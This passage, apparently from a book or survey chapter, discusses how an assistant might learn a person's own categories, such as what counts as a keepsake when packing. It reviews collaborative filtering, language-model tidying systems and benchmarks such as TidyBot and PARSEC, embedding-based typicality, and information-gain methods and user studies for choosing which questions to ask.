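If everyone keeps roughly half their stubs, a and b might both be 10, and one kept stub raises the chance that a person keeps the next one only from 50% to 52%. If half the population keeps nearly every stub and the other half keeps nearly none, a and b might both be 0.25, and one kept stub raises that chance to 83%. The average is the same in both populations, so an assistant that stored only averages would miss the difference.

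Collaborative filtering, the method behind many film recommendations, also fills in one person's unknown preferences from other people's known ones. A common version predicts how much user u will want item i as

μ + bᵢ + bᵤ + sᵢ · tᵤ

where μ is the overall average, bᵢ is how popular the item is and bᵤ is how readily this user wants things in general. The last term multiplies the item's hidden traits by the user's tastes. In the terms used earlier, bᵤ acts like a threshold, because it raises or lowers everything at once, and tᵤ acts like a criterion, because it changes the order. Suppose that the average person keeps both drawings and cables half the time, and that the hidden trait is +0.4 for drawings and −0.4 for cables. A user with a taste of +1 would then keep 90% of drawings and 10% of cables, and a user with a taste of −1 would do the reverse.

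Abdo and colleagues (2015) applied collaborative filtering to tidying. Their program treated each pair of objects as an item and predicted how much a user would like the two objects to share a shelf. Collaborative filtering infers an item's traits from what other people did with it, which is a weakness for Ruth's purposes. Nobody else has sorted her grandparent's mug, and other people's records labeled only "mug" would mostly describe mugs that their owners could replace.

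### A rule from a few placements

Language models offered a way to do without such records. Wu and colleagues designed TidyBot in 2023 on the idea that a model that can summarise text can also summarise a person's habits. In one of their examples, a user puts a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet. The program writes these placements as lines of code and prompts the model to complete a comment summarising them. The model's summary is that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. A second prompt combines this summary with a list of new objects, including black socks, which the model assigns to the closet.

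The summary also makes it easier for the robot to classify what it sees. The program extracts the category names from the summary and gives them to an image classifier as its only possible labels. The classifier was 95.5% accurate with these labels, but only 52.3% accurate when it had to choose among the names of every object in the tests.

Without the summary step, the model's accuracy on new objects in the text benchmark fell from 91.2% to 78.5%. Placing each new object with the most similar example gave 83.7% when similarity was measured with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and 67.5% when it was measured with WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of how words are related. With no examples from the user, the language model had only general knowledge of where things go and got 45.6%, compared with about 30% for random guessing among an average of 3.5 places. Adding the user's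 own examples improved accuracy much more than general knowledge did.

A single summary has the same drawback as using only the most probable rule. An assistant that keeps only "put paper in the moving box" has no record that "put mementos in the moving box" fitted the stub and the drawing just as well.

### Real people's shelves

The preferences in TidyBot's benchmark were neat rules written for that benchmark. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, collected arrangements from real people for their PARSEC benchmark. Each of 72 online workers arranged six sets of objects in one simulated setting, such as a pantry, a fridge or a display shelf. This produced 432 arrangements of 93 kinds of object in 15 settings. The researchers then removed some or all of the objects from one arrangement and tested whether each system could put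 them back where the person had placed them. The systems could use the person's five other arrangements, the objects still in place, or both.

| System | Method | Evidence about the user | Objects placed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | language model | earlier arrangements and current scene | 59% |
| APRICOT-NonInteractive | language model | earlier arrangements and current scene | 53% |
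| TidyBot-Random | language model | one earlier arrangement | 44% |
| ConSOR | trained on other users | current scene | 37% |
| CF (Abdo's method) | trained on other users | earlier arrangements | 28% |
| NeatNet | trained on other users | earlier arrangements | 28% |
| CF+ | trained on other users | earlier arrangements and current scene | 23% |

ContextSortLM, the researchers' own system, writes a set of rules for each earlier arrangement, then merges them into a single record that can list more than one acceptable place for an object. It did better than APRICOT-NonInteractive, which condenses everything into one description and tends to group too many things together. But ContextSortLM treats every placement as evidence, so a coffee mug once left in the fridge can distort its record.

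TidyBot's method scored 91% on invented preferences but 44% on PARSEC, even though it used GPT-4 on PARSEC and only a version of GPT-3 before. The tests differ in several ways. For instance, PARSEC has rows of identical shelves, and a person may not care which of two shelves holds the mugs. Real people were also less consistent than rules. For one fridge, Ramachandruni and Chernova compared five workers with two made-up users who followed rules like TidyBot's. Each worker's arrangements were less like one another, and the similarity between one person and another varied more. The comparison is small, but it agrees with the studies in which people changed their answers after a month. Since people don't always repeat themselves, no system could score 100%, and 59% may be closer to the best possible score than it looks.

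Pooling may still be useful despite its low scores. NeatNet and CF+ learn each setting separately, so with 72 people spread over 15 settings, they had only about four other people to learn from in each. Abdo's method could learn across settings but still scored only 28%. Ramachandruni and Chernova attribute this to the method looking at objects two at a time, which misses the wider context. The language models already had knowledge from a vast amount of text and needed no training on the other workers.

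The researchers also asked 108 online raters to study a person's earlier arrangements and say which systems' results matched that person's preferences perfectly. For settings with several types of surface, raters accepted ContextSortLM's arrangement in 61% of responses and APRICOT-NonInteractive's in only 7%. For shelves in a grid, they said in 27% of responses that no system had matched. The raters were guessing at a stranger's preferences, and some wrote that the preferences were unclear to them too.

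### Where a thing goes, and whether to keep it

An assistant can also infer a user's habits from what their containers already hold, so the user doesn't have to give examples. *RoboTidy* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds this approach into a benchmark with 500 simulated household scenes. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles both images and text, scans the containers, lists the objects in each, works out a rule and assigns each new object to a container.

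With only a view of the scene, Sun and colleagues' method chose an acceptable container for 92.7% of objects, and two examples per container raised this to 94.6%. In TidyBot's benchmark, the user's examples had doubled the score. The small gain here suggests that the scenes contained little about individual users that a system couldn't guess, probably because annotators decided beforehand which containers were acceptable for each object, using fixed criteria of attribute, function, safety and hygiene. One of the hygiene rules is to put waste in a trash bin, so the benchmark treats "waste" as a category everyone agrees on. It can test whether a robot chooses the bin for waste, but not whether it can predict what a particular owner would throw away.

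The other two benchmarks also mostly test where to put things. PARSEC came close to testing whether an object belongs at all, because the workers arranged only the objects they considered relevant. But the test questions include only objects that the person placed, so a system never has to work out that something doesn't belong. ("Acting while the boundary is uncertain" covers systems that can leave an object unplaced.) PARSEC also doesn't ask the same person to arrange the same things for a second purpose, so a system could score perfectly on it and still leave Ruth's drawing out for the accountant.

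A test closer to her problem would have people sort their own possessions twice, once for a move and once for a tax return, with "throw away" as one of the options. It would also need to record where each thing came from. PARSEC describes objects by kind, so all coffee mugs get the same description.

### Why similarity in text favours the average

A language model can supply a good prior for keepsakes only if it represents such categories roughly as people do. Programs that rely on similarity between words may have trouble with this. They represent each word as an embedding, a long list of numbers learned from the contexts in which the word occurs. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers, so "mug" ends up close to "cup" regardless of who owns the mug.

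Suppose an assistant scores a new thing x by its average similarity to the n things Ruth has kept, m₁ to mₙ, measuring similarity by multiplying the lists of numbers together. Then

(1/n) Σ x · mᵢ = x · m̄

where m̄ is the average of the things she kept. However many examples she gives, the score depends only on how well the new thing matches their average. That is central tendency, which Barsalou's 1985 experiment found to be almost useless for predicting typicality in goal-derived categories.

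Ranking items by an ideal can reverse their ranking by closeness to an average. If someone on a diet has chosen foods with 50, 100 and 150 calories, the average is 100. A yoghurt with 120 calories is much closer to that average than a piece of cucumber with 10, but the cucumber suits the diet better. To rank foods by an ideal, a program needs a direction, such as fewer calories, rather than a central point. Researchers have recovered people's judgments of size and danger from embeddings by measuring how far each word lies along a line from "small" to "big" or from "safe" to "dangerous". But someone has to choose the line according to the purpose.

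Several studies of embeddings fit this explanation. In *Lexical Search Dynamics in Taxonomic, Thematic, and Ad hoc Categories*, Hambric, Jones and Kumar gave people a minute to type as many members of a category as they could, then tried to predict the order of their answers, mainly from embedding similarity and word frequency. On a statistical scale, the best model's advantage over random retrieval was 69.7 for animals, 9.2 for things to rescue from a burning home and 3.0 for excuses for being late. Part of that gap comes from length, since people listed about seven fewer items for the ad hoc categories, which gave the models less to predict. But successive answers were also less similar to one another in those categories, so similarity was less useful for predicting their order.

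Edinger and Goldstone (2022), in *Getting Situated*, tested whether context helps programs guess what people put in a category. They took 91 ad hoc categories from the game show *Family Feud*, such as things children often lose, and gave programs 200 guesses to find people's seven most common answers for each. Programs with one fixed embedding per word found fewer than 0.5 of the seven on average. BERT, an early language model whose representation of a word depends on the surrounding sentence, found 1.5. When a longer prompt described the situation, BERT found 3, while the fixed embeddings hardly improved. All these scores are poor, and the programs are now very old, but describing the situation clearly helped BERT.

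TidyBot's results are less clear. WordNet did worse when people sorted by function (61.4%) than when they sorted by general category (69.1%), as the explanation predicts. CLIP's embeddings did about equally well on both (85.5% and 84.6%). However, when 40 people compared CLIP's placements with the language model's, they preferred the language model's, by the widest margin (60% to 11%) when the sorting was by function. Wu and colleagues give dress trousers stored with sweatpants as an example of the embeddings' mistakes.

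### Asking a model instead of comparing words

Even in taxonomic categories, embeddings capture typicality poorly. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared embeddings from more than 40 language models with classic human ratings of 1,049 items, including McCloskey and Glucksberg's. The models grouped the items into roughly the same categories as people do. But when the researchers ranked a category's members by similarity to its name, most of the correlations with human typicality ratings were below .2.

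These figures mostly describe words before a model has processed any context, so they may understate what it can do with a full description. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a model definitions of objects, with some worked examples, and examined the representations it formed just before naming each object. Similarities between these representations correlated at .78 with people's similarity ratings, compared with .46 for ordinary word embeddings. An assistant may therefore do better with "a chipped mug that belonged to my grandparent" than with "mug".

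The assistant can also ask the model for a judgment. Gupta, Haarer and colleagues, in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the typicality of things such as fruits and vehicles in five languages. Its rankings correlated with those of native speakers at .74 in French and .69 in English, but at only .46 in German, .44 in Spanish and .17 in Portuguese. The Portuguese norms came from children, which may partly explain the low correlation in that language. Pedrotti et al. (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, found low agreement between models and people for 187 Italian words.

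Nobody seems to have published a study comparing people's typicality ratings for ad hoc categories with a current chat model's, and *LECAT* (2026) describes the broader question of how language models learn to apply categories flexibly as underexplored. The closest recent evidence concerns shopping. People weigh a product's features differently depending on whether they are buying for pleasure or for practical use, but *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that language models don't change the weights as people do. The models' choices did shift when they were first shown eight other shopping problems labelled as being for pleasure or for use, even though the problems came without anyone's answers. If the same holds for sorting, telling a model that Ruth is doing her taxes may change its judgments less than it should, and first showing it some other tax-related decisions may help.

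### How much of a person a model misses

A prior from text could also be right about people in general and still be wrong about almost every individual. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured this with surveys in which language models predicted individual people's answers from descriptions of those people. They split each answer into the average answer to the question and the person's deviation from that average. To find out how much of the deviation was lasting, they used a survey in which roughly 2,000 people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart.

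The lasting part made up 61% of the variation in people's deviations. Only 6 percentage points of that came from a general tendency to answer high or low, which corresponds to bᵤ in the formula for collaborative filtering. The other 55 points were specific to the person and the question, such as someone's taste for jazz and dislike of cilantro. The language model recovered about a tenth of those 55 points, while a person's own earlier answer to the question recovered 58%. If keepsakes are anything like survey questions, most of what distinguishes Ruth from other people is in her particular choices, and a profile of her age, job and personality will be a weak substitute for seeing some of those choices.

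More detail in the description helped a little. In another of the surveys, the language model explained 0.1% of the variation in deviations with no description, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the person's full record of earlier surveys. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better. In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everybody was more accurate than using the language model. Ahn and colleagues also fitted a simple regression to the same records, training it on other people's answers to the question. It explained 9.0% of the variation where the language model had explained 4.4%, and 15.4% where the language model had explained 5.3%.

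This looks like the reverse of PARSEC, where the language models beat every method trained on other users. The results probably differ because the regression had well over a thousand people's answers to the exact question it was predicting, while NeatNet had the arrangements of about four people. Pooling should work best for things that many users have and treat in different ways, such as ticket stubs and old phone cables. There are no comparable records for a pebble from a particular beach, so an assistant will probably have to rely on a language model and whatever Ruth says about the pebble.

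Models' answers also tend to vary too little. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, had ten small open models each simulate many different people, using tasks that included Marti and colleagues' questions about animals and politicians. No model's answers were as diverse as real people's, and models were generally less diverse if they had gone through preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people or other models rate highly. In Gupta and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini's rankings of fruits had a median correlation of .89 between languages, compared with .42 for native speakers' rankings.

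Making the answers more varied doesn't solve the problem. When researchers trained GPT-4.1 further on people's survey answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But according to Ahn and colleagues, the model recovered less of what was specific to each person than it had before. An assistant that varied its guesses about keepsakes in this way would treat Ruth and Owen differently but still be wrong about both.

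A safer approach is to give the prior less weight. Suppose the assistant averages the shares from its 100 packing records with equal priors on the four rules. After Owen packs the stub and the cable, the probability that he wants the drawing is .246, instead of .706 with the records alone. The prediction for Ruth gets worse, because the mug's probability after her two examples falls from .873 to .746, but that is still well above the .576 she would get without any records. How much weight to give the records depends on how many users resemble Owen, which an assistant can estimate from how often its first guesses about new users were wrong. "Ready-made categories or the user's own" discusses whether a shared scheme should ever override what a user wants.

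## Choosing what to ask

The assistant can use language models and other people's records to learn what people in general keep. Ruth herself has to be the source for most of how she differs from them, and asking her may be the quickest way to find out. But she is in the middle of packing, so she will probably put up with only a few questions.

### Four kinds of question

The simplest question is whether an item belongs in the category, such as whether a person would keep a particular family mug. She can answer at a glance, but her answer depends on both her criterion and her threshold. If she says no, she might not care about family things, or she might care but not enough to pack this one.

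If the assistant instead holds up two things and asks which she would sooner keep, the threshold drops out because it is the same for both. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of such choices, gives

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v(a) − v(b))))

where v is a thing's score on the person's criteria. With the invented ratings of personal value from earlier, Ruth would pick the mug (9) over the stub (6) about 95% of the time, and the drawing (10) over the mug about 73% of the time. The assistant could learn her whole ranking from comparisons and still not know how much of it to pack.

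The assistant could ask Ruth for her criterion directly, with "What matters to you here?", and one good answer would cover the whole flat. However, she would have to put the answer into words, which is harder than pointing at a mug. The assistant could instead offer her a list of criteria to choose from. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four for where people put household objects: how practical the spot is, what is convenient out of habit, which things belong together and what is common sense. Those suit the question of which shelf to use, but none of them is the reason Ruth keeps the mug.

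The assistant can also ask what the sorting is for. Ruth knows whether she is moving or doing her taxes and can say so in a word. Her answer changes the probability of every rule, but it doesn't fully identify hers, because Owen would also say "moving".

### Ten answers for a thousand photographs

If the assistant already knows the criterion, it can find the threshold with few membership questions. Suppose Ruth has 1,000 photographs and the assistant has correctly ranked them from most to least valued. She could stop keeping them at any of 1,001 points in the ranking, including "keep none" and "keep all". The assistant first asks about number 500. If she would keep it, she would also keep the 499 above it, so the assistant asks about number 750 next. If not, it asks about number 250. Each answer roughly halves the possibilities. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten answers are enough.

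This method, binary search, assumes that every answer is right. If each had a 5% chance of being wrong, all ten would be right only about 60% of the time, and an early mistake could misplace the threshold by hundreds of photographs. But Ruth is more likely to make mistakes late than early. The early questions are usually about photographs far from her threshold, where she is consistent. The last few are about photographs she could go either way on, so her answers are nearly random, but a wrong one moves the result by only a few places. After six answers, about 16 possible thresholds remain, and Ruth's preferences may not be precise enough to narrow them further.

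A wrong criterion does more damage. Suppose the assistant searches Owen's box using Ruth's order: drawing, mug, stub, bill, cable, battery. (The bill and the cable tie, so their order is arbitrary.) It asks about the stub, the cable and the battery, and he answers yes, yes and no. Those answers fit the order, so the assistant has no reason to doubt it. It places the boundary between the cable and the battery, and so it also packs the drawing, the mug and the bill, none of which Owen wants. One more question about something it regarded as settled, such as the drawing, would have exposed the mistake.

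### How much an answer tells

When the criterion is uncertain too, the assistant needs a way to compare questions of different kinds. Entropy measures its uncertainty about the rule in bits:

H(h) = −Σ P(h) log₂ P(h)

Two equally likely rules give 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. The expected information gain of a question q is the amount by which its answer should reduce the entropy, averaged over the possible answers y:

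EIG(q) = H(h) − Σ P(y | q) H(h | y, q)

The statistician D. V. Lindley proposed this measure in 1956 for choosing experiments. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) used it to choose questions about what people like.

After Ruth packed the stub and the drawing, the assistant gave mementos and paper a probability of .424 each and "anything not dead" .153, which makes 1.46 bits of entropy. If it asks about the mug, there is a .424 chance that she says no, which leaves only the paper rule and no uncertainty. If she says yes, the paper rule is out, and mementos (.735) and "anything not dead" (.265) remain, with .83 bits between them. On average .48 bits are left, so the question is worth .98. (Mementos would have reached .822 if she had packed the mug unprompted, but the size principle doesn't apply to a thing that the assistant picked.)

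Asking about the cable would yield only .62 bits of information on average, because she will probably say no. Asking about the battery would yield none, since all three rules exclude it. A question that revealed the rule outright would yield the full 1.46 bits.

Whether the assistant should just ask Ruth for her rule depends on how reliably she can state it. The last column of the next table assumes that she is wrong 5% of the time when asked about any one object, but 30% of the time when asked to pick her rule from a list of the three.

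| Question | Bits, if she never errs | Bits, with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Would you keep the battery? | 0 | 0 |
| Would you keep the cable? | .62 | .41 |
| Would you keep the mug? | .98 | .70 |
| Would you keep the mug, the bill, both or neither? | 1.46 | 1.12 |
| Which of these three rules are you following? | 1.46 | .37 |

With these error rates, asking for the rule is about half as useful as asking about the mug. Ruth would have to name her rule correctly about 83% of the time for the two questions to be equally useful. Asking about the mug and the bill together is the most useful because each rule would lead to a different answer, and Ruth only has to judge two objects. If she says "neither", the assistant learns that its list of rules may be wrong.

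The same calculation can include effort if each question is scored as EIG(q) − λc(q), where c is the time it takes to answer and λ converts time into bits. Suppose λ is .05 bits per second, and Ruth needs 3 seconds to answer about the mug, 5 for the mug and the bill, and 15 to think about her rule. With errors included, the scores are .55, .87 and −.38, so the assistant shouldn't ask for the rule at all. A full account would also subtract the expected harm from a wrong guess, which matters most before the assistant deletes something.

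The error rates in the table are invented, but people do seem to describe their preferences less well than they act on them. Handa and colleagues asked people to rank what mattered to them in a news article, but the rankings poorly predicted which articles they then chose. This may be partly because a ranking doesn't show how much more one thing matters than the next. A participant in another study wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu".

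### Letting a language model ask

That participant was one of 388 in an experiment reported in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes and then predicted how they would judge new cases, a method called generative active task elicitation, or GATE. The cases concerned which articles a person would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like email addresses. GPT-4 invented test cases for some people to judge, asked others yes-or-no questions, and asked others open questions. Another group wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead.

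Questions led to better predictions than the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons. The yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on all three topics, though for the loaf of bread the study was too small to rule out chance. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph. For email addresses, only the invented test cases reliably beat asking nothing, and the paragraphs made predictions slightly worse.

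GPT-4 chose those questions by its own judgment. OPEN, the system that Handa and colleagues presented a few months later, calculates which question to ask. GPT-4 first lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science. A Bayesian model tracks how much weight the person might give each feature and picks the comparison with the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 then puts the comparison into ordinary language and illustrates it with two made-up articles.

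About 40 people tried each version of the system, which was tested on how well it predicted their choices in 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. OPEN's predictions improved more and sooner than those of GPT-4 alone. Part of the advantage came from how it interpreted the answers, since the Bayesian model also predicted better than GPT-4 when both used the same questions and answers. Predictions were much worse when people had to read the comparisons as bare lists of features, so even a well-chosen question needs clear wording.

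*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method for a robot that puts groceries in a fridge. A language model writes five descriptions of what the user might want, each consistent with the same two demonstrations. It then writes two yes-or-no questions for each pair of descriptions, 20 in all. To estimate how informative each question would be, the model answers it as a user with each of the five preferences would. The version in the PARSEC results asks no questions.

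In 100 test cases with a simulated user, APRICOT found the right preference 58% of the time, compared with 35% for a system that asked nothing. Two systems that let the language model choose the questions asked more than APRICOT but scored 39% and 43%. APRICOT needed an average of 2.15 questions, compared with more than seven for the system that scored 39%. Even a perfect questioner would need an average of 2.4 yes-or-no questions to single out one of five equally likely descriptions. APRICOT can ask fewer because it stops as soon as one plan is good enough under the descriptions that remain likely. If every likely description puts the milk in the door, the robot doesn't need to find out which one is right.

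Both systems used GPT-4, so the size of their advantage over letting a language model choose its own question is out of date. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) still uses that approach as a baseline, prompting a language model to pick, from several candidate questions, one that is specific, answerable and likely to narrow down what the user means. Like any fixed list of rules, APRICOT's five descriptions may not include the right one.

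### When guessing did as well

Asking is not always better than guessing. In APRICOT's easiest cases, where the demonstrations always put the same kind of food in the same place, the system that asked no questions did as well as the two that let a language model choose the questions.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison. Its simulated users wanted the same problem explained in different ways, for example with humour or formal definitions. Each system could ask five questions before a language model wrote the explanation. A score of 0 means the explanation suited the user no better than a generic one, and 100 means it was as good as one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences.

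| Method | Questions | Score, across four subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model, told to ask | 5 | 18–31 |
| The same model, trained to ask by trial and error | 5 | 55–76 |
| Average preferences of other users | 0 | 72–82 |
| CAPE, the researchers' Bayesian system | 5 | 77–87 |

Assuming that everyone is average scored much higher than using the untrained questioner. But the questioner had no information about other users, so this was not purely a test of asking against guessing. CAPE had records of other users, and its five questions raised the score by only four to six points above the average-based guess. Little of that gain came from choosing questions carefully, because random questions, with the answers interpreted in the same way, matched CAPE's five-question result after six questions.

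This is because each user cared about only two to four of the 15 things CAPE could ask about, so most questions were about things that didn't matter to them. CAPE made progress because it had learned which preferences go together. For example, a user who rejected a chatty tone probably wanted formal definitions. Without those correlations, it hardly improved on the average however many questions it asked. For Ruth, this suggests that a question about one mug is useful mainly for what the answer implies about everything else in the flat.

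Larger models have had trouble with this too. In *PrefDisco* (2025), the set of tests that Bose and colleagues adapted, 21 leading models of the time tried to tailor their answers to simulated users. In 29% of attempts, the tailored answer suited the user less well than a generic one. Current models may do better.

With real people, more questions don't necessarily make a description easier to apply. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps people define vague qualities of student essays, such as originality. The tool estimates how many interpretations a description still allows and keeps asking questions while there are too many. Thirty-two people tried both this tool and an ordinary chat with a language model, which could also ask questions. Their ratings of how well they could express what they meant did not differ significantly between the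 two.

The tool's estimate of ambiguity rose after 46% of answers and fell after 48%. As one participant explained "strong reasoning" in more and more detail, adding empirical evidence, credible sources and the way a writer combines findings, the estimate rose from 39 to 62 out of 100. Each new requirement was clear enough but left open how to measure it. The tool kept asking another participant how to tell that an essay is good, and the participant reported "coming up against its fundamental absence of taste". Ruth might feel the same if an assistant pressed her to define a keepsake, though she could easily sort a drawer of them.

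### What questions do to the person answering

In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) looked at the effort of teaching a household robot. As a person handles things, the system watches through smart glasses and asks about them aloud. It scores each possible question from 0 to 2 for relevance to what the person is doing and from 0 to 2 for later usefulness to the robot, then multiplies the two scores. It therefore never asks a question that scores 0 on either measure, even if the other score is 2.

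Eighteen people tidied three sets of five objects in a mock home. In one round they decided for themselves what to teach a robot, in another the robot questioned them afterwards, and in another it questioned them as they worked. Overall workload was about the same in all three rounds, but the kind of effort differed. On a seven-point scale, people rated the burden of working out what the robot still needed to know at an average of 4.67 when they led the teaching, 2.87 when the questions came afterwards and 2.72 when they came during the task. They had to think back more to what they had been doing when the questions came afterwards (5.33, against 3.56 during the task). Weak evidence suggested that questions during the task interrupted people more, but 11 of the 18 still liked that arrangement best.

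One participant said that without the questions they would hardly have mentioned how they used things or where they usually put them. This fits Marti and colleagues' finding that people overestimate how many others share their concepts, since people are less likely to explain what they assume others already know. The robot study measured effort, not whether the robot learned more. Its participants were young adults handling objects the researchers supplied, so none of them had to explain a real keepsake.

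Answering questions can also make people review recommendations less carefully. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 180 people recommendations for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of every three recommendations broke a requirement that the person had in front of them. For example, a lock would take two weeks to install when the person needed it within one. People who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they reviewed each recommendation for an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others.

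People in the study were most likely to accept a fault in the part of the decision that the assistant had asked about (60%, against 43% for faults elsewhere). So if the assistant asks Ruth about her family things and then mistakes the mug for one from a supermarket, she may be less likely to notice. Because the recommendations followed people's answers about their preferences, the study can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal result. Either way, the assistant still needs to show Ruth what is about to go in the bin, even after she has given it a few good answers.

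### Choosing the thing and the words

The best thing to ask about depends on what the assistant is unsure of. The next table uses the threshold model from "How people differ, and how one person varies", with the same invented ratings. In the middle column, the assistant knows that Ruth judges by personal value, but her threshold is equally likely to be 5 or 8. In the last column, it knows that her threshold is 5, but she is equally likely to be judging by personal value or by usefulness, which is Owen's criterion.

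| Ask about | Bits about the threshold | Bits about the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Child's drawing | .05 | .91 |
| Chipped mug | .11 | .87 |
| Ticket stub | .30 | .07 |
| Phone cable | .01 | .87 |

Asking about the stub is the best way to learn Ruth's threshold, because its rating of 6 lies between the two possible thresholds. Even so, her answer would give less than a third of a bit of information, since she wavers over borderline things. It would reveal almost nothing about her criterion, because she and Owen would both probably keep the stub. Asking about the drawing would reveal more about her criterion but almost nothing about her threshold. An assistant that always asked about whatever it found hardest to classify might keep asking about things like the stub and never find out that it had the wrong criterion.

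Contrast pairs work best when the two things differ in one respect that matters. Asking Ruth to choose between her grandparent's mug and a new one from a shop tests whether a mug's origin matters more to her than its condition. Her choice between the mug and the cable wouldn't show her reason, because they differ in almost every way.

Even a well-chosen question can be worded in a way that suggests the answer. Hu and colleagues instruct their system not to assume anything the user hasn't confirmed, so it should ask "What do you usually drink from this cup?" and not "Why do you only use it for water?" By the same standard, "Is this mug special because it was your grandparent's?" is a poor question, because Ruth may agree out of politeness and the assistant would mistake its own guess for her reason. "Would you keep this one?" leaves her free to say no. Zheng and colleagues guarded against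 leading questions by giving every option both a benefit and a drawback. An assistant could do the same when it asks whether a photograph of the drawing would be enough.

A list of options also limits what people can say. Ruth can't report that she is saving things for her child if the only choices are mementos, paper and anything that isn't dead, so the list needs a "something else" option. It also needs a "doesn't matter" option. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) tests how language models deal with ambiguous requests. Its simulated user answers an irrelevant question by saying that it has no preferences and that the model should use its best judgment. But one of Holter and colleagues' participants complained that the tool got stuck on a question that didn't interest them at all, whether they preferred stories with ambiguous endings or no loose ends.

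## When the category changes during use

Ruth may not yet have answers to the questions in the last section. Three drawers into her packing, she finds a bundle of postcards from a colleague she liked but hasn't thought about for years, and she has to decide whether her keepsakes include things from people like that. Her decision will affect what she does with the next bundle, and perhaps how she feels about the cards she threw away an hour ago.

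### The same 200 pages, four weeks apart

*Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) uses the term "concept evolution" for changes in a person's idea of a category while they label examples of it. The paper studies people who label data to train software, for example by marking which web pages are about travel. In a 2016 talk, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, Saleema Amershi described a test in which nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, an expert gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times.

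The students who judged fish and sports twice were about as consistent, so wavering alone might explain that figure. But the researchers also tested whether each expert's changes were balanced between "yes" to "no" and "no" to "yes", as they should be if the boundary is fixed. For an expert who changes 37 labels, which is about the average, a split of 24 to 13 is within the usual range of chance, but 25 to 12 is just outside it. Six of the nine experts failed this test, which suggests that their boundaries had moved. But the test can miss a change of criterion, such as Ruth's when she turns to her tax return, because that moves things both into and out of the category.

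Ordinary labelling tools offer only fixed categories such as "cat" and "not cat". Kulesza and colleagues built a tool for structured labelling, which lets people make groups inside each category, name them, and later move, merge or split them. Someone who comes across a cat poster can start a group for posters and decide later whether they all count as cats. Another version also recommends a group for each new item and shows similar items. People who used structured labelling revised their labels more, labelled more consistently and preferred it to the traditional kind. Ruth could similarly keep postcards from colleagues in a separate pile and move them all at once if she changed her mind. However, she could apply a rule consistently and still regret the result.

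*The Exploratory Labeling Assistant* (2018) describes analysts who likewise start with loosely defined categories and refine them as they read. *Agile Deliberation* presents a system that encourages this refinement. It breaks a concept into sub-concepts, then asks people about borderline images and adjusts a classifier to fit their answers. Over 18 sessions of an hour and a half each, its F₁ score, which penalises both wrong inclusions and wrong omissions, was 7.5% higher than that of automated ways of breaking down the concept and over 3% higher than that of deliberation by hand. So borderline things may be more useful to ask about than the earlier calculations implied. Asking Ruth about the ticket stub may prompt her to settle on a threshold, even though it reveals little about one she already has.

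### Preferences that people make up as they go

In experiments published in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two kinds of bet, one with a good chance of a small win and the other with a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. Slovic later argued that people often have no stored preference, so they construct one when asked, and the form of the question affects the result. A question about price, for instance, draws attention to the amount of money. If Ruth's preferences work like this, she might rank two things differently when asked which she would save first than when asked what she would sell each for, and neither ranking would be more genuine.

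The opposing view is that some preferences are stable and people retrieve them. In *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), 160 people repeatedly rated their everyday preferences over 13 weeks. They also named experiences they had planned and six preferences each one might affect, then rated those preferences before the event and again two weeks later. An event counted as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Only 17.5% of 470 events met that standard, and some of those changes may have been ordinary wavering. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) also points to stability. In its records of what people engaged with online, interest in a category kept recurring in 77% of 1,554 cases and faded in 13%.

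Both accounts can be true of the same person. Ruth already knows whether she wants her child's drawing, but she has to work out what she thinks of the colleague's postcards. An assistant can reasonably treat her choice about the drawing as lasting and her first few choices about postcards as provisional. It should also record what it showed her and how it asked, because both may have shaped her answer.

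### A word agreed for one job

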